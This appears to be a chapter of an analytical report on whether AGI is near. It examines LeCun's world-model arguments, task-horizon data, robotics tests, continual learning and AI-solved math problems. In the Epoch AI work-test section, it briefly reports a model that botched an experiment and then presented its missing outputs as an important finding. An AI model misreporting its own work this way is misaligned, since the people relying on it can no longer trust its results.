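The theorem therefore has no direct bearing on AI as companies build it. Their methods have to work on text, images, code and the tasks that people care about, and can fail on nearly everything else that a computer could generate. Van Rooij and colleagues are right, and Guerzhoy agrees, that AGI isn't inevitable in the strict sense, because nobody has a procedure that is guaranteed to find it. But engineers rarely have such a guarantee. Companies solve large scheduling and routing problems every day, even though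 the general versions are NP-hard, because the cases they meet have structure that their methods can use. Experiments will have to show whether human behaviour has enough structure of this kind, but so far learning from it has worked far better than the theorem would suggest.

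## LeCun's argument for world models

Yann LeCun accepts that a machine could learn to be as intelligent as a person, which van Rooij and her colleagues consider infeasible. He objects that the leading systems learn mostly from text, and that they do so by predicting the next token. In November 2025 he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) to try a different approach. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models will become more useful for writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling them a dead end in July 2026.

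LeCun thinks that what scaled learning lacks is mainly a world model, along with lasting memory and the ability to reason and plan. He speaks of "human-level" intelligence because he denies that any intelligence is general. In his talks, he supports his case with two short calculations, one about errors and one about data.

### Errors that build up

LeCun argued in 2023 that because a language model builds on each token it has written, one bad token can send an answer off course for good. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

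(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this problem without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the model never recovers from an error. If a model catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. People also rely on correcting their mistakes, since hardly any programmer can write a thousand lines correctly without running them. The chatbots of 2023 rarely went back over what they had written, but reasoning models often do. LeCun could call that the redesign he asked for, though the models still write one token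 at a time.

### How long a task models can finish

The nonprofit METR measures something close to n, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people first do each task in a large set, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to how long the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

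*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The older figures below come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last column applies LeCun's formula, treating each minute of human work as one step and a work week as 40 hours.

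| Model | Released | Time horizon | Implied error rate per minute of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 16% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 0.03% |

By this estimate, the error rate fell by a factor of about 550 in three and a half years. LeCun's formula shows that long tasks need a very low e, but it does not determine how low e can go.

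The recent horizon estimates are rough. Lee notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) had measured how long humans took for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in that set and relied on estimates for the others. But even a horizon of 5 hours would imply an error rate of 0.23%, about one-seventieth of GPT-4's.

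The formula seems to pose a bigger problem for work that has to be right nearly every time. By the same arithmetic, a model that finishes half of all 40-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. METR says that measuring 99% success would take many more tasks, but it expects a similar trend at that level. If so, and if task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models would go from 35 minutes to 40 hours at 99% success in a little under two years, which is a fairly short delay.

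### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula also predicts how failures should be spread across tasks, and the data don't fit that prediction. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is near the limit of what the model could do. If every attempt had roughly a 50% chance of success, all six attempts at a task would have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. But GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts at about a third of these tasks and failed all six at another third. So tasks of the same length can't all have the same error rate. Errors within a task could still be independent, since a task with a very high e would also produce six failures.

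*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Under LeCun's formula, by contrast, a model that finished 95% of 2-minute tasks would finish only 46% of 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty does rise with length, so going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks is much harder than going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones.

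OpenAI's records of its own research work provide one more check. Its agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, which would give 21%, well below 35%. In March the two rates were 23% and 13%, and squaring the first gives 5%. This check is loose because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may keep the hardest long ones for themselves.

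These figures also imply a much shorter time horizon than the work week that METR's tests suggest. An agent that fails more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of perhaps three hours, less than a tenth as long. Naam uses such data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, overstate what AI can do in real research by a large and growing margin. METR itself warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, because they are self-contained and a program can check the result.

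LeCun's formula can't explain this gap, since the tasks being compared are equally long or shorter. Success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. The agents need more than the ability to avoid slips over many steps to do the second job well.

### What a four-year-old has seen

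LeCun's calculation about data starts from the 16,000 hours that a child has spent awake by the age of four. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and he assumes that each carries about one byte a second. So the child has received

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A large language model trains on perhaps 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes, which is a large part of all public text. A small child has taken in as much data through the eyes. LeCun infers that text alone will never be enough, because most of what people know about the world doesn't come from language.

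The estimate varies widely with its assumptions. In early 2024 LeCun assumed ten bytes a second per fibre and a smaller body of text, and calculated that the child had seen 50 times as much data as the model. In the later version the two amounts are about equal. LeCun drew the same conclusion both times, so it probably doesn't depend much on the ratio.

The bigger problem is that a byte count doesn't measure knowledge. Most of a child's visual input, such as the wall and the cot, repeats what was there a moment earlier. LeCun replies that redundancy helps, because a system can only learn by prediction if some parts of the data predict others. That is true up to a point, but in Chollet's accounting, data that a learner has already absorbed add no experience, and the thousandth hour in the same bedroom must add almost none. Text holds far more knowledge per byte. The sentence "unsupported objects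 fall" takes up about 25 bytes and sums up what a child learns from dropping things many times.

Children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason, so intelligence doesn't need 10¹⁴ bytes of vision. It may still need contact with the world, since these children have touch and hearing. The count also leaves out children's actions. A toddler who pushes a cup off a table sees what the push did, which is hard to learn from watching alone.

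If a shortage of visual data were the real obstacle, companies could fix it quickly. LeCun points out that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube about every half hour. The leading models now also train on images, so a comparison based on text alone is increasingly inaccurate. LeCun's case therefore rests on his claim that next-token prediction is the wrong way to learn from video.

### Predicting without the details

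A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. In footage of a car approaching a junction next to a tree, the car's path is fairly predictable but the movement of each leaf is not. A model that has to produce every pixel uses much of its capacity trying to predict how the leaves will move.

LeCun's 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", proposes a way round this called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the visible part of the video, x, into a list of numbers, s_x. A second encoder turns the hidden or later part, y, into s_y. A third network, the predictor, predicts s_y from s_x, and training reduces the distance between the prediction and the actual s_y. The system never has to generate y, so the encoders can drop the leaves and keep the car.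 *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), a summary of the paper, notes that the two encoders can differ, so x could be video and y sound.

A system can do well in this kind of training without learning anything. If both encoders produce the same numbers whatever the input, the predictor is always right. Developers need an extra mechanism to prevent this, and a common one is to make the second encoder's weights a slowly updated average of the first's.

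To plan, the predictor also takes an action as input, and the system then works as follows:

1. It encodes what the camera sees now, and a picture of the goal.
2. It tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor, each of which leads to a predicted state.
3. It picks the sequence whose predicted final state is closest to the goal.
4. It carries out the first action, looks again and starts over.

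LeCun also calls for prediction at several levels. Someone travelling abroad plans to get to the airport without planning each step to the front door. LeCun wants a stack of JEPAs that work the same way, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail.

The best-known results come from V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in June 2025, while LeCun was still there. Meta trained the model, which has about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of footage of robot arms with a record of how the arms moved. In two laboratories that were not in this footage, V-JEPA 2 used an arm to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in the right place 65% to 80% of the time. It took about 16 seconds to choose each movement, while a rival model that generated video took about four minutes. An earlier version scored 98% on a test of telling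 possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. Language models that could process video did little better than chance on the same test.

Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, so these are good results for LeCun's approach. But V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old can do far more than the robot. Errors also built up when the model predicted many steps ahead, and the researchers had to give it pictures of the intermediate stages for pick-and-place tasks. LeCun's formula applies to any system that feeds its predictions back into itself, including his own. His remedy is for the system to observe its surroundings again after every action, which a language model working as an agent can also do.

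AMI is meant to take the idea much further. It raised $1.03 billion, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the project "starts with fundamental research" and won't release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports that AMI's Pascale Fung argued at a conference in July that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate video. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, human-level AI has to wait for work like this. AMI gave no date for its first world model when it announced the funding.

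But LeCun may be wrong that language models can't have world models. The programs Astra wrote to predict its ARC-AGI-3 games were world models in the ordinary sense, though only of small grids with fixed rules. LeCun's position is more plausible for the physical world, which is harder to model.

### Robots in November 2026

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. In a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. They succeeded 96% of the time and corrected gaps in the trays on their own, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The system is built on Google's Gemini models, not a JEPA. It learned from human demonstrations and thousands of simulated trials, which the language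 model Gemini 4 Argon generated from a filmed scene, as Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains.

A robot that does this is useful, but the job is repetitive, and the robot had weeks of extra training. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said closing the last 4% would be difficult, and its head of robotics, Carolina Parada, said developers have to trade accuracy in specific jobs against breadth. A toddler doesn't face that trade-off in nearly the same way. On this evidence, LeCun could fairly say that Google has a good factory robot but not yet a general one.

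Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a more direct test of breadth, in which Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera on its head. Each model wrote code to move the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models got five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and could save notes for the real attempts, which took place in rooms they hadn't seen. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

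Most of the failures involved controlling the robot's hands. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano. But no model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher the models placed five dishes in total. Every time a model moved a box to a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish even though they had information that it was fragile.

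Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes a similar split in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which briefly beat specialised robot models to lead a benchmark called RoboDojo, though it had to pause for seconds between movements. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, it won on tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and struggled with precise handling. A slightly different mix of tasks would have put another model on top.

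LeCun's argument predicts this pattern, in which the models do well where text helps and badly where a child relies on years of touching things. The balance controller also supports him, since Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and can't control a humanoid at all without a separately trained controller. This evidence matters less for a forecast, because an AGI could just as well be a language model plus a controller, much as people stay upright without consciously directing their muscles.

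Some of the weakness also comes from how engineers connect the model to the robot. In an experiment Laurente-Ticong describes, real robot arms had to stand three bottles upright. With better control software and the same Astra model, successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The models are also improving quickly. On the humanoid test, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later, scored 71.0.

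Robotics experts have already misjudged how long such gaps last. The designer of a set of household challenges for humanoid robots expected some, such as putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of force. Robots passed within months using only cameras. He said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that apparently "you just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works".

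## Learning on the job

Most tests of AI measure what a system can do in one sitting. An employee is usually worth much more after six months than on the first day, and some critics think AI lacks this kind of improvement, called continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made this case in "Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner", an essay published on the podcast's site in June 2025. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These short, text-based tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models "5/10" at them. He still hired people because they noticed small things, thought about what his audience liked and got better, while the models did not improve with practice.

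Patel compares teaching a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. When a student makes her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

### What a deployed model keeps

Suppose a human editor and a language model start the same job, and both cut a joke that the host wanted to keep. The host explains why it should have stayed. The editor remembers, and after a few dozen corrections has a feel for the host's humour that neither of them could fully put into words. The model can store the correction in several places, each with a different weakness.

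| Where the correction goes | How long it lasts | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context (the text the model is working on) | Until the session ends or the context fills up | The model starts afresh next time |
| Notes or a summary | As long as someone keeps the file | They hold only what the model thought to write down |
| A searchable store of past work (retrieval) | As long as someone keeps the store | The model has to look for the right item at the right moment |
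| The model's weights | Until later training overwrites it | Developers usually change the weights only when they retrain, using data from many people |

Patel saw the first two in practice. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote one and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good, but by the next session it had lost this grasp of his style. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, summarises a long session to save space. Afterwards it often undid an improvement that had taken him and the model a lot of work to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Keeping a model's private reasoning helped a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, but a game doesn't last for months, as a job can.

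### Why updating the weights is hard

The obvious remedy, training the model on each correction as it arrives, risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples alone damages what a network has already learned.

A network with two weights can show how learning a new example can spoil an old one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. In a new example, the correct output for (1, 0) is also 1, but the network outputs 0.5. Because the second input is 0, training on this example alone raises w₁ to 1 but doesn't change w₂, as in Marcus's copying experiment. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 1.5 for the old one. Training on both examples together would have produced weights of 1 and 0, which fit both.

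Developers avoid most of the damage by training on large, mixed batches. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the AI researcher Khurram Javed gives the example of Cursor, which makes programming tools. As he understands it, Cursor combines data from many users into a single update to its model. This works for lessons that suit everyone, but Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

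Feedback is also scarce. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the problem to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and training then applies that one grade to every step, so the model learns nothing until it has finished. People can tell much earlier that they are doing badly. Sutskever compares this ability to a value function, a part of some learning systems that estimates partway through how well things are going. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn, because the teenager can feel which turns went wrong.

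### Sutton on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is an awkward critic for supporters of scaling because many of them revere his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". It argued that general methods that make use of more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In September 2025 he discussed with Patel whether language models are a dead end. Sutton objects that they learn from what people have written, not from the consequences of their own actions.

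In the 2026 podcast he called language models an amazing breakthrough, but said fluent language is only a fifth to a quarter of intelligence. He finds it absurd to say that a system has expert ability if its "weights never change" once it is in use. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

Their main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. They say that training on artificial data doesn't solve this, because somebody has to know what data to make. To make data for training a drone to navigate by echo like a bat, for example, an expert must first work out what the echoes would be like, whereas the drone could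 learn this by flying.

This is a good argument that an agent has to keep learning, but it doesn't show that what the agent learns has to be stored in the weights. A model that keeps notes on the part of the world it deals with is also adjusting its approximation. Javed accepts that context can hold some of what a system learns, but thinks the weights must change as well. He points to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk, then learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. No written note could replace such a deeply ingrained habit. The example is convincing for bodily skills, but less convincing for a job that is mostly reading and writing.

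Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed and have the system learn those speeds, so that most weights would barely move with each new example. This couldn't prevent forgetting in the two-weight network, where the new example can change only w₁, but a large network has many more weights that could change instead. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, as in his group's continual backprop algorithm, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety a network starts with. Adding units mainly keeps a network able to learn new things, which is a separate problem from remembering old ones.

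Nobody has shown that this works in a system the size of a leading language model. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than adapt an existing one, and that results would almost certainly get worse before they got better. He thinks the large companies are too tied to their products to accept that. Even so, Sutton hopes to have a much better form of continual learning within "the next couple years". He agrees with the critics that something basic is missing, but doesn't conclude that it will take long to find.

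After interviewing Sutton, Patel remained unpersuaded that language models are a dead end. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared them to fossil fuels, which aren't renewable but weren't a wrong turn for civilisation. Imitating people, he argued, can give a model a starting point for learning from experience. He expects language models to reach AGI first, and then to build successors that work much as Sutton wants.

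### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever thinks the most basic problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He describes a model that does very well on hard tests but introduces a second bug when it fixes the first, then brings back the first when told about the second.

He explains this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that companies also choose training tasks with the public tests in mind, which would raise scores more than ability.

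Like Chollet, Sutskever doubts that inherited knowledge can explain the whole human advantage. Such knowledge may help children see and move, but people also learn mathematics and computer code reliably from little practice. He concludes that people may simply have "better machine learning". This seems plausible, though the better learning method could itself be inherited.

He also thinks the term AGI has misled people. If it means a finished mind that can already do every job, no human qualifies, since people know little and rely on continual learning. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who can learn to be a doctor or a programmer. This idea is much closer to the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI than to the one in OpenAI's charter.

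Like Sutton, Sutskever gives no reason to expect a very long wait. He says that people are proof that such learning is possible, and that he has ideas about how to do it but can't discuss them. He allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make them harder to match.

### How much language a learner needs

The gap in sample efficiency is easiest to measure in language. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on that much text or less. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

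The ratio overstates how much text models need to learn language. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, at least on the contest's own tests of things like grammar and sentence meaning. The amount of text a child encounters is evidently enough for a model to learn a good deal of grammar, and much of the rest of a large model's training text must go towards knowledge that no 13-year-old has. But these small models can't hold a conversation as a 13-year-old can. The 2024 organisers also found that entries which used more computing power tended to do better, so contestants were partly making up for scarce data with extra computation. That is reasonable for a company with a data centre, but it helps less when a model has only six comments from its manager to learn from.

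### Testing memory and practice

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To identify what AI models still lack, it scores them in ten areas taken from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and speed. Each area counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

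The zero partly results from how they define the ability. They treat very long contexts as a workaround that hides the lack of real memory, and if workarounds don't count, any model with frozen weights will score about zero. The equal weighting, however, is too lenient, because a system with full marks everywhere else would score 90% even though, on Patel's argument, it might be unable to hold down a job.

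A more practical test is to let models use their workarounds and see whether they improve. The research group Epoch AI does this with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness. A single play of the part Epoch AI uses takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current rules:

1. The model gets the rulebook, a card reference and a map, and plays ten times. There are 21 objectives, which it has to discover for itself.
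2. Only the last two plays count, and the better of them is the score. The model knows this, so it can use the first eight to experiment.
3. The record soon outgrows the model's context, and the software condenses it. To be sure of keeping a specific lesson, the model has to write it in a notes file.
4. In a separate run, the model plays only twice. The difference between the two scores shows how much it gained from the extra practice.

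Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported the first results. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely improved, even over 30 plays. Careless moves in the game cause "fatigue", which uses up the player's cards and so shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and a random player takes 3.5. Opus and GPT-5.5 took 2.1 and didn't learn to avoid it. They also kept choosing similar decks of cards, although the choice of deck can double the highest possible score. When an experienced player wrote them a strategy guide, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

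By October the results had changed. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten plays than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Opus 5.5 therefore gained more from its own notes than the models of early summer had gained from an expert's, though Epoch AI had changed some of the conditions between the tests. Epoch AI also reports that since GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. Its human testers could spend up to 60 hours on the game. Thirteen stayed to the end, and the best of them achieved all 21 objectives.

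Astra's success was helped by a card it had found that let it skip much of the tiring travel. The best human tester used the same trick. Finding it by experiment is a good example of learning, but Epoch AI wanted to measure broader skill, so it banned the card and ran Astra again for the published score.

An outside audit in July found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the models tidy their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused, since it regards keeping useful notes as part of the ability being tested. This is fair if the aim is to see what models do unprompted, but a company that made its agents tidy their notes might see more learning. On the other hand, practice seems to stop helping models quite early. Epoch AI dropped its 18-play runs because the additional plays made little difference, whereas people can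 need dozens of plays to master the game.

### Real work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 of its own tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI could hand a task over to a model only if the model met 100% of them.

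Most of the failures were errors of judgement. Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities. None of them met the standard for employees on any task.

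"None on any task" is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch AI had begun to automate it. If researchers remove tasks from the test once a model can do them, the models will always fail most of the remaining tasks.

The exercise also doesn't test learning on the job. Each model got a task and its materials but not six months of corrections, and a new employee might not meet the standard in the first week either. The Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects, provides clearer evidence about whether this lack of experience explains AI's failures. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did 15.8% of the projects at least as well as a professional, up from 2.5% for the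 best agent when the index came out. Freelancers often do such projects for clients they have never met, so a lack of months on the job can't be the main reason AI failed at the other 84%.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection to Patel's essay in 2025. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but thought that on most tasks other weaknesses hold models back first. In programming, for instance, models couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or were bad at working independently. If he was right, the ability Patel described is only one of several that models lack, but models can also become much more useful before they gain it.

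### Notes, retraining and copies

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on each kind of office work to automate it within five years. Patel estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. Much of their disagreement is about whether training an AI for a job in advance can replace learning it on the job.

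Training a model in advance can replace learning on the job for skills that every employer wants, such as using a spreadsheet, because a company can teach the model once and then copy it. Patel objects that people don't need a special course for every piece of software they might use. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. That overlooks the companies' commercial reasons, since they have products to sell this year and would pay for the training even if they expected it to be obsolete by the next.

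Notes work well for facts about one workplace, such as who approves invoices. It is harder to give a model skills that are both local and hard to put into words, such as a feel for one host's jokes. Retraining the model for everyone won't supply them, and a summary will probably lose them. But a model needn't rely on a summary if it can reread the examples. A two-hour conversation is perhaps 20,000 words, or 27,000 tokens, and some recent models can take in nearly a million tokens. Patel could show such a model about 18 episodes, or four months of a weekly show, each before and after editing. His own experience of writing with a model suggests that it would learn a good deal from them. But it might not use them all well. Before joining Epoch AI, Hong published a study of how models get worse as their inputs grow longer, according to her staff page, Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong*.

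Greenblatt thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples), with a little reinforcement learning, would solve Patel's podcasting problem, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. In his view, people also learn by noticing what went well and adjusting, so models differ from them only in degree. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. An author of AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that developers could use a cruder method, retraining on data from the job every week, then every day, until something more elegant replaced it. Neither proposal needs the new kind of network that Sutton and Javed want to build, though both still have to deal with forgetting.

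Machines have an advantage over people because they can be copied. If one copy learns to do tax returns and another learns to run a warehouse, a developer might combine what they learned. Patel thinks such a system could effectively become a superintelligence without any further advance in method. But combining lessons is harder than copying a file, because two clients may want opposite things, and a law firm won't let a model use what it learned from one client's papers when working for that client's opponent. General skills would spread to all the copies, but many local ones would have to stay with the copies that learned them.

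In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. That December he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, that it would be real progress, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which developers have kept improving since GPT-3. The board-game results fit the gradual start he expected, but they offer less support for his estimate of five to ten years, because the leading models went from learning almost nothing to learning something useful in about four months.

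## Solving posed problems and inventing new ideas

An AI that learned a job as quickly as a person would still be doing a job that someone else had defined. After models solved the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, the critics shifted to arguing that AI can solve problems that people pose but doesn't originate ideas or questions. The ARC Prize Foundation calls this the invention gap.

A new idea in mathematics might be an unusual combination of known methods, a new method, or a question that nobody had thought to ask. In 2026 AI did a great deal of combining known methods in unusual ways. The evidence on new methods and new questions is thinner, and some of it concerns judgement more than invention.

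### ARC-AGI-4

According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not only applying known ones. ARC Prize had written in its September analysis of GPT-6 Astra that it was exploring how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems.

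A test of invention is hard to design because the designers need a way to recognise good answers that they didn't think of themselves. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't have this problem because every game has a fixed goal, so a program can detect when a player has won and count the moves.

The foundation can partly answer the charge that it sets a new test whenever AI passes the old one. It warned of ARC-AGI-3's limits in advance. ARC Prize's page on its definition of AGI also describes skill acquisition and abstraction as prerequisites for an intelligence that can "ultimately accelerate innovation", so invention was part of its purpose before Astra.

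But the definition concerns how efficiently a system learns the skills that people can learn, and doesn't include invention. One could count invention as such a skill, but most people never devise an important theory or method. The earlier tests were persuasive because ordinary people solved puzzles that the best AI couldn't. A test that required real discoveries would lose this advantage, since most people would fail it too. The foundation could avoid this problem by testing the small-scale invention that children show when they make up a game with a ball and a fence.

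ARC-AGI-4 will be a fair refinement if ordinary people can do the tasks and the foundation says in advance what score would close the gap. If neither holds, it will look more like a retreat. Either way, a new test gives little evidence of how long the gap will last.

### Open problems solved in 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that any such gap is small. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI and people working closely with it resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when they resolved at most four in any year.

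Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. One might have expected them to make up most of the AI results, because a single counterexample refutes a general claim and finding one can be a matter of searching long enough.

In mid-August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at five well-known lists of problems and found only three problems that someone had solved with AI that year, which it called weak evidence of faster progress. Less than two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI published solutions to 372 problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company gave its agents about 4,000 problems, of which they solved roughly 9%, and that it has not said which ones they failed to solve. The average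 solution took only as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with a public model. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave the model a single prompt in most cases.

People had posed the problem in all these cases. djbinder's ranking could hardly include a question that AI had posed, because a problem has to appear in many papers to rank highly. These results therefore show how well AI solves stated problems, but they are almost no evidence of whether it can pose good ones.

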